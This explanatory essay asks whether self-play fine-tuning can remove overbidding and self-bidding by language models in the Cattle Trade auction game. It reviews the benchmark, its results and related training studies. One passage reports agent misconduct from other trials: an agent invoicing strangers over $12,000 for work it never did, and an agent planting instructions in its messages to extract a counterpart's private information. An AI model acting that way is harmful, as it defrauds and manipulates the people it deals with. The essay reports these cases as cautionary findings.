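# Can self-play fine-tuning remove the strategic mistakes that language models make in multi-agent economic games?

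## What is being proposed, and why would anyone test it?

Self-play fine-tuning trains a language model further by having it play a game against copies of itself and strengthening the decisions that led to good results. Game programs have learned this way since the 1990s, and researchers now apply the method to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. *CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, May 2026) introduces a benchmark (a standard test) in which language models play a card game of auctions, bluffs and trades. Several models repeatedly bid more money than they held (overbidding) or raised their own standing bid when nobody else had bid since (self-bidding). *CATTLE TRADE* suggests in its last paragraph that self-play training of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, "could test whether strategic failure modes such as self-bidding are trainable away".

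That sentence is the entire proposal. It doesn't specify which model to train, which algorithm to use, or what result would show that the training had worked. The models played all 242 games in the paper without any further training. An earlier workshop version of *CATTLE TRADE* covered six models and 33 games, so the project has since added games but no training. A search in early December 2026 found no paper, code release or post that reported running the proposed training on Cattle Trade, so for now the evidence has to come from other games.

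The proposal appears in a short list of future work. Two other items on the list would test rival explanations for the same mistakes. One is to give stronger models a full reasoning budget. All seven models in the study were cheap and ran at low reasoning effort, and a mistake that disappears when a model thinks for longer needs no retraining. The other is to have people play the same game, since novices may make the same mistakes.

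Self-bidding is also an awkward example because it may be deliberate. An auction in Cattle Trade ends only when every bidder passes in the same round, so a lone bidder may raise its own bid on purpose. Müller and Müller warn against treating the self-bidding rate as a pure error rate. Self-bids make up more than half of the bids from their code agents, which follow hand-written rules and use no language model. These agents never overbid, so overbidding is the cleaner target.

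### Prompting, fine-tuning and self-play

An experimenter can change how a language model plays by changing its prompt, the text it receives before it answers, or its parameters, the billions of numbers set by training. A prompt change might add a line telling the player to count its money before each bid. Fine-tuning changes the parameters so that the model makes fewer impossible bids with the same prompt. Müller and Müller gave every model the same neutral rules and an instruction to play optimally, with no advice about counting money or watching whether rivals were still bidding. They concede that some of the failures may come from that prompt. An experimenter who rewrites the prompt and retrains the model at the same time will not know which change caused any improvement.

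The test needs open weights because the experimenter has to run thousands of games, choose the reward, update the parameters after each batch and perhaps keep old versions as opponents. A company that sells access to a closed model may offer fine-tuning, but on its own terms, which don't allow that much control. Of the seven models in the Cattle Trade study, only DeepSeek v3.2 has downloadable weights, and with several hundred billion parameters it is too big for most university groups to retrain. A first experiment would more likely use a model about the size of those trained by self-play in *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which had four or eight billion parameters. Nobody has published how often models of that size overbid in Cattle Trade, so the experiment would have to begin by measuring that.

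There are two main kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, such as records of games in which a strong player passes once the price exceeds its budget. Liu and colleagues trained a comparison model this way, using 25,000 game records produced by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model plays the game without examples to imitate, and training makes the actions that led to better-than-expected results more likely. A player that dropped out of a ruinous auction and went on to win would become more likely to drop out next time. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on open-weight models that bargain over a price.

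Imitation and reinforcement learning are likely to fail in different ways. Imitation passes on the teacher's habits, including bad ones. Reinforcement learning can correct a mistake only if it affects the result, and the final score in Cattle Trade doesn't count overbids separately. An overbid hurts the player indirectly, because the rules force an overbidder to reveal its money and the auction starts again. The learner has to detect that effect despite the noise in a game that lasts 50 to 60 turns.

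Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a model plays against copies of itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the classic loop. A program plays a tournament against itself and records each position, the move it chose and the game's result. It then retrains its neural network on those records, and the new network plays the next tournament. Programs of this type, such as AlphaGo, also search ahead through possible moves, but the language-model version in *SPIRAL* does not. One model plays both seats, and the prompt specifies which seat it is playing. In Cattle Trade, four copies of one model could fill the table, and a copy that had learned to bluff would face three others that had learned the same. The alternative is fixed-opponent training, in which the opponent never learns and the model can get good at exploiting that opponent's quirks and at little else.

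Game theory gives a reason to expect this loop to help. In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses add up to zero, as when two people play poker for each other's money. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each sign at random a third of the time, since every reply to such an opponent does equally well on average. In two-player zero-sum games, suitable forms of self-play are mathematically guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy there cannot be exploited. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* starts from the observation that most language tasks are at least partly cooperative, so the guarantee does not cover them. It also does not cover Cattle Trade, which has four players and scores that do not add up to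 a fixed total.

### Why an economic game suits the test

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and ordinary negotiation does not provide one. Negotiation, unlike mathematics or code, "has no intrinsic verifier", according to a negotiation benchmark from May 2026 quoted in Feedbagel's summary, *TERMS-Bench*. Someone who reads the transcript of a sale cannot tell whether the buyer did well without knowing what the seller would have accepted. In a game, the software tracks every player's cards and money and applies the scoring rule at the end, so no human judge or second model is needed to grade the play.

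Cattle Trade also logs every bid, offer, counteroffer and choice of cards, so researchers can count mistakes separately from the score. They can detect an overbid, for example, by comparing the bid with the money the bidder had at that moment. They need the separate count to test whether training removes mistakes, because training responds to the score, and a model could get much better at winning while still overbidding at the same rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite overbid in 0.35% of its auctions and still ranked second among the seven language models.

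Opponents in these games also react to how a model plays. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) tested five language-model agents in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion against varied opponents. It notes that such games require agents to infer an adaptive opponent's intentions and to handle partly shared and partly opposed interests over many turns. A model cannot memorise the right answers as it could for a fixed quiz, because a player who always accepts face-down offers will soon receive worthless ones. Reactive opponents make the effect of training harder to measure. If a model overbids less after training, the reason may be calmer opponents rather than a change in the model, unless the test holds the opponents constant.

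A card game about livestock is a narrow setting, and Müller and Müller acknowledge that it is untested whether the failures carry over to other economic settings.

### What "trainable away" has to mean

Müller and Müller do not define the phrase. On the loosest reading, it would mean that the mistake becomes rarer after training, which is too easy to achieve to be worth much. A useful definition requires that the mistake disappear without a change to the prompt, that it stay absent in conditions the model did not train on, and that no other mistake replace it.

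The model must get the same prompt before and after training, with the same rules, wording, and space for notes, so that any improvement can be attributed to the training.

The Cattle Trade software can create new test conditions by varying the number of players from two to five, the size of a set from two cards to five, and the number of animal types from one to ten. The published experiments used only one configuration, so the others are available for testing. A model might train in games among four copies of itself and then play against three code agents or four unfamiliar opponents. A harder test would be a different game that also involves a budget. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that self-play can produce "brittle competence", and a model that stays within its budget only against its own copies would be a good example. How widely the improvement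 must transfer is partly a matter of taste, but an improvement limited to Cattle Trade would seem to matter little outside the benchmark.

The last condition rules out models that avoid the counted mistakes but get worse in other ways. A model that always passes will never overbid or self-bid, but it will play terribly. A model might also avoid overbidding by bidding too low everywhere and letting others collect the animals for very little. Training can also damage something that nobody was measuring. Liu and colleagues found that without one correction in their method, models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty passages where the reasoning should have been. They call this "thinking collapse", and someone who tracked only the overbidding rate could miss it.

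A negative result would also be informative, but harder to interpret. The code agents work on structured data with exact arithmetic, whereas a language model has to find how much money it has in a page of text and keep track of it from turn to turn. Müller and Müller acknowledge that some overbids may happen because the model misreads or forgets something, not because its strategy is bad. Rewarding wins should help a model that has learned a poor bidding habit, but may do much less for one that misreads how much money it has. Researchers could not tell from a failed training run alone which problem the model had.

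### Who needs the answer

Companies are already building agents that trade. Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* shows engineering teams how to get a commerce agent running in days. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a trial from the spring of 2026, agents haggled over participants' real belongings and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also varied which model represented participants, without telling them. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, the stronger model closed about two more deals per person and got $3.64 more on average for identical items, and people with the weaker model did not always notice that they were doing worse. A buyer may therefore never find out that their agent regularly bids against itself.

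The same trials suggest that instructions matter little. In the spring, telling the agents to bargain harder had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. Anthropic's September follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), re-ran its book-trading markets dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is a fairly weak reason to look at the parameters, because a large model and a small one differ in many ways, and the comparison does not show that self-play could make the small one trade like the large one.

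Other trials ended worse. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a shopkeeping agent to give away its entire stock, including a games console and a live fish. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, and one had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done (the company voided the invoices). 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Financial Times, describes how Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran over 180,000 negotiations between agents. In one, an agent planted instructions in its messages to try to trick its counterpart into leaking private information.

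None of these is a Cattle Trade mistake, but they matter to the proposal because self-play on an economic game would reinforce a goal close to "make as much money as possible." A firm would be worse off if the training removed overbidding but led to more fake invoices.

Overbidding is worth studying, even though a single line of code can prevent it, because it is easy to count and because a training method that cannot remove it is unlikely to do better on mistakes that no filter catches. Cattle Trade has a faster auction mode in which the software cuts an impossible bid down to the money the player holds, and any business could do the same. But such a filter works only for mistakes that can be defined in advance. No comparable line of code will stop a model from paying too much for an animal whose set it will never complete, or from conceding too early to a seller who is bluffing. If a firm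 learned that training could not remove overbidding, it would have good reason to keep using ordinary code to check its agent's spending.

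## Which mistakes do language models make in Cattle Trade?

Müller and Müller name four failures that recur in their games: overbidding, self-bidding, opening a trade with no money, and adapting poorly to what opponents hold. They also found that the weakest model never adjusted its bids to the stage of the game. On the evidence they publish, only overbidding is clearly a mistake. This is because of the rules, which they took from *Kuhhandel*, a card game Rüdiger Koltze designed in 1985.

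### The rules

The deck has 40 animal cards, four for each of ten animals. A complete set of four is worth between 10 points (chickens) and 1,000 points (horses), and an incomplete set is worth nothing. A player's final score is the total value of their complete sets multiplied by the number of those sets. In Müller and Müller's example, three mid-value sets worth 1,250 points together score 1,250 × 3 = 3,750, which beats the two most valuable sets at 1,800 × 2 = 3,600. In a more extreme example from the rule sheet of Ravensburger, the game's German publisher, five sets worth 1,160 points together score 5,800 and beat three sets worth 1,390, which score 4,170.

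A player's score is the total value of their complete sets multiplied by the number of sets, so a card's worth depends on what its owner already has. For example, a player with three sets worth 1,250 points in total has a score of 3,750. Completing the chickens, the lowest-value set in the game, raises the score by 1,290 points to 1,260 × 4 = 5,040. Paying a high price for a chicken is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

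Each player starts with 90 coins: four 10s, one 50 and two cards worth 0. Nobody gives change, so a player who owes 60 and has only a 100 card pays 100. The bank pays every player 50 coins when the first donkey turns up, then 100, 200 and 500 for the next three. Including the starting coins, each player gets 940 over a whole game, most of them late. Leftover coins are worth nothing at the end.

On each turn, a player either auctions the top card of the deck or challenges someone to a trade. In an auction, the other players bid, and the auctioneer then either sells the card to the highest bidder or uses the buy-right to keep it by paying that bidder the amount of the bid. If nobody bids, the auctioneer gets the card for free. Bidders therefore risk letting the auctioneer keep the card cheaply if they bid low, and paying a rival a lot of money if they bid high. If a player overbids, the auction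 restarts, and in the benchmark a second overbid eliminates that player from the auction.

A trade challenge needs two players who own the same animal. The challenger lays money cards face down, and the opponent sees how many there are but not their values. The opponent can either take the money unseen and give up the animal, or make a face-down counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the players swap offers and keep the money they receive, and whoever offered more wins the animal. One animal card changes hands, or two if both players hold a pair. Players can bluff with cards worth 0, so three face-down cards may be worth 150 coins or nothing, but a counteroffer of 10 beats a worthless offer. After three ties, the challenger wins.

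### Who played and who won

Seven models from four companies took part: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, and DeepSeek v3.2. Müller and Müller also wrote three code agents. TrackerAgent records every card and payment it can observe, estimates each rival's money and bids just above that estimate. SetRaceAgent pursues complete sets almost regardless of cost. EconomyAgent spends at most a fixed fraction of its money per turn.

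Of the 242 games, 60 were played only by language models, and 168 had one language model playing against three code agents. The remaining 14 were exploratory games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its figures are less certain. Before each decision, a model received its own cards and money, the other players' animals, about ten recent events, and its own notes of up to about 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Müller and Müller capped each reply at 4,096 tokens.

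The ranking uses 98 of the games and TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates skill from the order in which players finish. The table gives each player's rating and three of Müller and Müller's measures of behaviour.

| Player | Type | Rating | Overbids (share of auctions) | Self-bids (share of bids) | Points per coin spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | model | 30.1 | 0.00% | 21.7% | 1.77 |
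| TrackerAgent | code | 28.7 | 0.00% | 58.7% | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | model | 28.0 | 0.35% | 6.8% | 1.46 |
| SetRaceAgent | code | 27.3 | 0.00% | 67.0% | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | model | 26.4 | 0.43% | 4.8% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | model | 23.9 | 0.49% | 75.4% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | model | 22.6 | 0.47% | 74.6% | 0.74 |
| EconomyAgent | code | 22.1 | 0.00% | 59.6% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | model | 21.8 | 0.87% | 9.1% | 0.69 |
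| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | model | 20.5 | 1.20% | 78.5% | 0.23 |

Gemini 3 Flash won 72.9% of its four-player games, compared with the 25% expected if all players were equally good. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* lists it in the top two at Werewolf, a game of hidden identities and accusations, so its lead is probably not specific to Cattle Trade.

TrackerAgent came second, ahead of six of the seven models. Müller and Müller remark that no model matched its card counting, even though the models received the same observable information. This comparison slightly favors TrackerAgent, because it stores everything it observes, while a model has access to only about ten recent events and whatever it wrote in its notes.

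The order of the top players is also uncertain. Each code agent played only 28 of the 98 games, four against each model. The 99.7% interval for TrackerAgent's rating, 25.1 to 32.3, includes the ratings of all five leading players. Luck also has a large effect, because one extra set multiplies the whole score. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 6,232 points with a standard deviation of 4,026, and it scored nothing in at least one game. The larger group of mixed games does support the overall pattern. Against seven different line-ups of code agents, Gemini 3 Flash won 67.9% of its games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50%. DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all had lower average scores than every code agent.

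### Overbidding

Like the code agents, Gemini 3 Flash never overbid. The other six models overbid in 0.35% to 1.20% of auctions. Their rates follow the ranking, except that DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.4 Nano, which differ by 0.02 percentage points, are out of order.

These percentages represent very few events. Each of the 40 animal cards is auctioned once, and a player can bid in about 30 of those auctions, since players cannot bid in the ones they run. At 1.20%, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would overbid once every two or three games. At 0.43%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have overbid about twice in 14 games. Müller and Müller give no confidence intervals for the behavioural measures, and the counts are too small for the differences between the middling models to be meaningful.

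Overbidding is so rare that it can hardly explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite finished last. Müller and Müller write that the model depleted its money through overbidding, but the penalty for an overbid doesn't take any coins. The model must have spent the money on bids that it could afford but shouldn't have made. Overbidding looks more like a symptom of poor play than a major cause of it. This is a problem for the proposed training, because a model that stopped overbidding would win only slightly more often, so a reward for winning does little to discourage the error.

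Forgetfulness poorly explains overbidding, because the message that asks for a bid includes the player's total money and the penalty for bidding more. The message also permits overbids ("You may bid more than you can pay"), and a player could use one to raise the price for an auctioneer who wants the card, since an auctioneer who uses the buy-right pays the highest bidder. This would usually fail, because auctioneers usually don't use the buy-right. Even TrackerAgent, which used it more than any other player, did so in only 34.4% of its decisions as auctioneer.

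### Self-bidding

The self-bidding rate is the share of a player's bids that it made while already the highest bidder. In the most striking case, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 coins over 49 rounds of one auction while everyone else passed. It offered as much for one card as the bank pays a player for all four donkeys over a whole game. If it had passed after its opening bid, the auction would have ended at 10.

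That run looks like poor play, but Müller and Müller point out that a single trace cannot rule out deliberate escalation by a bidder who badly wants the card. The self-bidding rates across all players are even harder to interpret as errors. The discussion in *CATTLE TRADE* includes self-bidding among the failures that "never surface in code agents", but the paper's figures show that 59% to 67% of the code agents' bids are self-bids. TrackerAgent ranks second with a rate of 58.7%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks ninth out of ten with a rate of only 9.1%.

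Among the seven language models alone, those that self-bid more tend to get worse results, but the relationship is loose. The rank correlation is about 0.54 on the published figures, where 1 would mean the two rankings match perfectly. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The rank correlation between overbidding and worse results is about 0.96.

A lone bidder can have sensible reasons to raise its own bid. A higher bid may deter a rival who is thinking of joining in. It also makes the buy-right more expensive for the auctioneer, who can keep a card for 10 coins if the winning bid is 10 but has to pay 100 if the winner has gone up to 100. The code agents may not self-bid for these reasons, though. TrackerAgent is supposed to bid just above a rival's estimated budget, which should normally take one bid, so its repeated raises may come from code that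 doesn't check who is leading. Its ranking shows that a player can self-bid often and still do well, but not that self-bidding helps.

Müller and Müller add to the difficulty by counting individual self-bids rather than the auctions in which they occur, so one long run like DeepSeek's can contribute dozens, while a player who jumps straight to a high price contributes at most one. The rate also depends on the opponents, because a player whose rivals pass early will bid alone more often, whatever its own habits. In the 98 ranked games, a code agent always played against two other code agents and one model, whereas the models mostly played each other.

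The prompt may even encourage self-bidding. Every bidder, including the current leader, receives the line "To win, bid HIGHER than current price". A model can identify itself as the leader only by matching the player number on the "current winner" line with its own number at the top of the message. Both that message and the rules given to the models omit that a leading bidder can pass and still win. A model that treats passing as dropping out would raise its own bid every round, which would be reasonable given the information it has.

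Müller and Müller therefore seem right to read the rate as a "within-auction raising propensity", and a lower rate after training would not by itself show that a model had improved.

### Trade challenges without money

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly challenged other players to trades after running out of money. In one game it challenged for a goose with no money cards, so any counteroffer of 10 coins would beat its offer. The challenged player learns how many cards an offer contains, so the empty offer could not work as a bluff. It might have worked at a real table, where Ravensburger's rules let a challenger hold out an empty hand as if there were money in it. The obvious alternative was to hold an auction, which costs the auctioneer nothing and brings in money if anyone bids.

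Some challenges without money are sound, however. Under Ravensburger's rules, players must make trade challenges once the animal deck is empty, so a player with no coins may have no other move. A worthless offer is also safe against an opponent with no money. The opponent can only accept it or match it, and the third tie gives the challenger the card. Gemini 3 Flash used 0-value bluffs against bankrupt opponents and offered rich ones more than 500 coins for valuable animals. Müller and Müller saw no such price discrimination in the weaker models.

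They publish traces of challenges without money, but no rate. The closest measure is the share of a player's offers that consisted entirely of 0 cards, which also includes bluffs by players with plenty of money. It was 25.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 27.0% for TrackerAgent and 8.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the workshop version, Müller and Müller reported that pure bluffing strategies did badly, but TrackerAgent's record in the larger study suggests that frequent bluffing is fine for a player that knows how much money its target has.

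Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted 51.1% of the face-down offers it received, while TrackerAgent accepted none. Accepting so many is risky because 23% to 31% of the offers from each of the three code agents contain only 0 cards. But like the bluffing rate, the acceptance rate doesn't measure errors, because a player who doesn't need the animal may be right to take the money.

To count any of this as a failure, a researcher would have to check what the player could have done instead in each case. A fairly safe definition would be a challenge with no coins, made against an opponent who has money while there are still cards to auction. That is stricter than anything Müller and Müller count, and it might leave few cases.

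### Spending too much, or at the wrong time

Müller and Müller measure how aggressively a player bids by dividing each bid by the face value of the animal's complete set and averaging the results. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 0.26 early in the game to 2.49 late, and TrackerAgent rose from 0.06 to 1.92. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite stayed nearly flat, from 2.07 to 2.08. *CATTLE TRADE* treats the steep rise as a rational pattern that the weakest models have failed to learn.

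Some of that rise would happen without any strategy, because the bank's payments increase each player's total about tenfold, from 90 coins to 940. Gemini 3 Flash's bids rose by about the same factor. Keeping bids flat while everyone else's money grows does look like a failure, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite spent so much at the start that it may have had little left to raise its bids with. Its flat bids would then be a result of the early spending rather than another mistake. Raising bids is also not enough to do well. DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.4 Nano also bid more aggressively late in the game, reaching 1.65 and 2.09, and both finished in the lower half.

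The measure is crude because a few cheap animals can dominate the average. A bid of 40 coins counts as 4 for a chicken and as 0.04 for a horse. Face value is also the poorest guide to what these cheap animals are worth. Paying far above face value can also be worthwhile. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash did so to complete a fourth set, which gained it about 1,800 points.

Capital efficiency avoids this problem by dividing a player's final score by all the coins it paid out. In the median game, Gemini 3 Flash got 1.77 points per coin and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 0.23. The best players spent between 600 and 750 coins per completed set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite spent 1,193. Müller and Müller emphasize that efficiency goes with rank, but the connection is partly built in, because the final score decides who wins and is also the numerator of efficiency. Capital efficiency confirms that Gemini 2.5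 Flash Lite wasted money but doesn't show which decisions wasted it, so it can't be used to count mistakes.

Careful spending doesn't guarantee a good result either. Claude Haiku 4.5 bid an average of 0.31 of face value, and it overpaid less than almost any other model when it won a trade after a counteroffer. But it completed fewer than 1.7 sets per game, against 3.96 for Gemini 3 Flash. A model trained not to bid recklessly could easily end up playing like this.

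### Bad reasoning, bad reading or a bad prompt?

Müller and Müller suspect that the main problem is reasoning rather than the shared prompt, because the code agents avoid overbidding with simple conditional logic and no instructions in words. This argument is weak because the programmer who wrote the code agents had already done the reasoning about budgets. The code agents' success shows that the budget check is easy to program, but not why a language model would fail to make it.

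Research on other auctions suggests that, besides choosing a poor strategy or misreading numbers, a model may reason correctly and then bid something else. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) had small reasoning models pick a bid from a menu, where the best bid could be calculated exactly from market data. The models passed over the best bid even when the values in their own written reasoning ranked it first, and their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. In a test on eBay data, wrong answers cost the models 7% to 17% of what a simple calculator would have earned. For the Qwen models and an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, more than half of that loss came from choosing the highest bid. Cattle Trade requires a short explanation with every bid, so researchers could check whether overbids there follow the same pattern. If they do, extra thinking time might not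 help much, but training that acts on the bid itself might.

How long a model reasons does not seem to matter much in Cattle Trade. The two best models were Gemini 3 Flash, which produced about 1,500 tokens per decision, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which produced about 80. Running one model at several levels of effort would be more informative, since this comparison is between different models.

Models also bid differently when an auction is presented more simply, which is the main finding of *Engineering Simplicity* (2026). The paper examined the plans that models write before bidding, including in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best policy in such an auction is to bid exactly what the item is worth to oneself, but many models relied on rules of thumb from ordinary auctions. A Gemini model bid $43.90 for an item worth $44 to avoid a loss that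 could not have occurred, and GPT-4o bid $14.50 for an item worth $14 to improve its chances of winning. Cattle Trade has unusual rules and has been run with only one presentation, so some of its models may also have been following habits from more familiar auctions.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence that language models also mismanage budgets outside Cattle Trade. It gave agents research tasks and a limited budget for searches and stronger models. On 115 tasks that needed expensive research, GPT-5.4 rarely paid for it even when the budget was large enough. On 72 tasks where cheap evidence was enough, all three models tested spent more as their budgets grew, although the tasks didn't require it. These errors, like Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's, concern how much to spend, and none is an overbid.

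The seven models are also no longer close to the best available. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra joint first on its general index of model ability, and also listed a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had recent models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a hidden team deceives the other players. The models improvised bluffs and carried out secret schemes together, though Patel saw limits in their long-term strategy. The game involves no money, so it offers no evidence about how models manage budgets.

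Nobody appears to have published Cattle Trade results for any of these newer models as of early December 2026. They may well never overbid, since Gemini 3 Flash played about 50 games at low effort without overbidding. If so, overbidding is a problem only in small and cheap models, and training it away would help only people who have reason to use them.

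## Can better prompts fix such failures, or does it take training?

Training beats prompting in most studies that compare the two on games of this kind, but the prompts in those studies were mostly short advice. A prompt that a model had refined over 2,000 games did about as well as training. Nobody has published the comparison for Cattle Trade, which has only been run with one neutral prompt.

Researchers often try changing the prompt first, because it takes little compute and works on models whose parameters outsiders cannot change. Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, had pairs of models haggle over a balloon priced between $10 and $20. After each game, another copy of the model read the transcript and wrote three suggestions, which were added to one player's prompt for the next game. As the seller,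 GPT-3.5 Turbo raised its average price from $16.26 to $17.03. Three random tips from a list of ten written by the researchers raised it to $16.83, so most of the gain seems to have come from having any advice at all. Over five rounds of feedback, sellers bargained harder, getting better prices but closing fewer sales. One weaker model did not act on the suggestions, and another failed at basic bargaining, turning down $10 before accepting $8.

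Written advice can make play much worse. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) gave models strategy playbooks for three games of hidden identities. GPT-5-mini wrote one set of playbooks from the rules alone and revised it twice. Using this set lowered its average rating by 157 Elo points, which means it would win 29% of games against a formerly equal opponent. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage missions, the playbook's advice was to sabotage every mission that had both spies on it. This exposed them both, and spies who followed the advice won 2% of their games. A playbook that GPT-5-mini wrote after reading ten of its own games raised its rating by 51 points, mostly because the model got better at playing the werewolves in Werewolves. Three more rounds of play and rewriting produced no playbook as good as that first version.

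There is less evidence on prompts about budgets. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) describes a programming contest in which agents spend credits on every action. The most aggressive prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 13.2 to 14.7, and long worked examples lowered it because reading them used up credits. The paper concludes that cautious or aggressive spending is intrinsic to a model. But doubling the budget did not raise the score either, so a prompt that improved spending probably could not have helped much in this contest.

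### A price war between firms

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, built two simulated markets, tested a harness in each, and then trained a model to do better. The harness added instructions, memory and reflection around an unchanged model. In the first market, The Crash, five firms sell the same good to 50 consumers for 365 days. Each firm starts with $500, and every day it sets a price and decides how many units to buy at $1 each. It also pays $2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5% of its cash, so a firm that bought and sold nothing would last about 51 days. A firm leaves the market permanently once its cash falls below zero. Each consumer who turns up looks at a few firms at random and buys from the cheapest.

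When consumers compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 10 of 15 for GPT 5.4 and none of 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and the survivor then charged 3.42 times the unit cost. Sonnet's firms settled on a price of 1.94 times the unit cost without any help. Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times, so these results cover only 15 firms per model.

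The Stabilizing Firm harness instructs a firm to act as a "price anchor", never sell below its costs, and not match competitors' price cuts, and it reminds the firm of its most successful past days. When each consumer looked at only one firm, harnessing three of the five firms was enough to keep bankruptcies at 20% or lower for all three models. When consumers compared three firms, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell to 7% only with the harness on all five. GPT 5.4 had more bankruptcies with three harnessed firms (over 80%) than with none, although 15 firms are too few to attribute the increase to the harness. When consumers compared all five firms, more than 65% went bankrupt for every model, even with the harness on every firm.

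The rules of the market explain much of this pattern. Consumers who see one firm cannot compare prices, so a firm loses little by keeping its price high. Consumers who see all five buy from the cheapest, so a firm that refuses to match a lower price sells nothing unless the cheaper firms run out of stock. The harness contains the same advice to hold the price for both markets, although it is good advice in the first and ruinous in the second. A Cattle Trade prompt with a rule against ever paying above face value would have the same weakness, because the rule would be wrong for a card that completes a cheap set.

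### A used-car market with fake sellers

In the second market, The Lemon Market, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest operator controls up to nine of the sellers and advertises cars in poor condition as better ones. Buyers see up to five listings, each with a price, a description and usually the seller's reputation. Reputation is the share of positive votes among the seller's last ten. When the reputation of a seller controlled by the operator falls below 0.3, the operator replaces that seller with a new identity whose reputation starts at 0.8.

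Buyers with no harness already avoided most of the fraud. When three of the twelve sellers were fake, they earned less than 5% of the revenue, and when nine were fake, they earned 10% to 17%. Buyers protected themselves partly by not buying, and bids fell from about ten per round to six as the number of fake sellers rose. The Skeptical Guardian harness gives a buyer the usual price range for each level of quality, a warning that some sellers lie, and instructions to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. With six fake sellers and Gemini 3 Flash buyers, the harness cut the fake sellers' share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much, and the buyers went from large losses to roughly breaking even.

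### Training on top of the harness

Karten and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, to play the two harnessed roles. The model first imitated 500 examples of correctly formatted answers. It then went through 27 rounds of reinforcement learning in the price war, with 32 games each, and 7 rounds in the car market, with 16 games each. The price-war training took about 24 hours. Three years earlier, Fu and colleagues had dismissed reinforcement learning as too expensive.

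The trained buyer's reward was

0.4 × fraud detection rate + 0.3 × buyer's gain + 0.3 × market health,

where the gain is the true value of a car minus its price, rescaled. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from its original behavior. In its usual form this penalty can turn negative for a single token, which pays the model to drift, and training collapsed until the researchers squared it.

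An adaptive curriculum made the games harder as the model improved. All five firms played the stabilizing role until 60% of firms survived. After that, some games had only four stabilizing firms, and the schedule allowed as few as one if survival passed 85%. In the car market, the number of fake sellers rose from three to about seven.

In the price war, the stability score (the share of firms that survive, reduced for volatile prices) rose from 0.39 to 0.64. Survival rose from 21% to 87% during training. It also rose from 0% to 68% among firms without the harness, because the trained firm no longer joined in the undercutting. The adaptive curriculum doesn't seem to have helped, since training only on the easiest setting gave a stability score of 0.64 and the mixed settings gave 0.62. In the car market, fraud detection rose from 88% to 92%. That gain is small, and detection varied between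 87% and 95% during training, but the model maintained its detection rate against more fake sellers. It bought honest cars only 17% to 33% of the time, so some of its success came from buying little.

Karten and colleagues' main result is reported as an Economic Alignment Score, the average of stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and profit. Training raised Qwen's score from 0.47 to 0.79, the best of 20 models. Hermes 3 405B, which is 45 times larger, came second with 0.72, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60. But Karten and colleagues describe their training as reinforcement learning on market episodes scored by this same measure. A model trained on a measure should beat models that were not, so the ranking is weak evidence of general economic skill. The score also leaves out what consumers pay in the price war, where the trained firm's price settled near $2, twice the unit cost.

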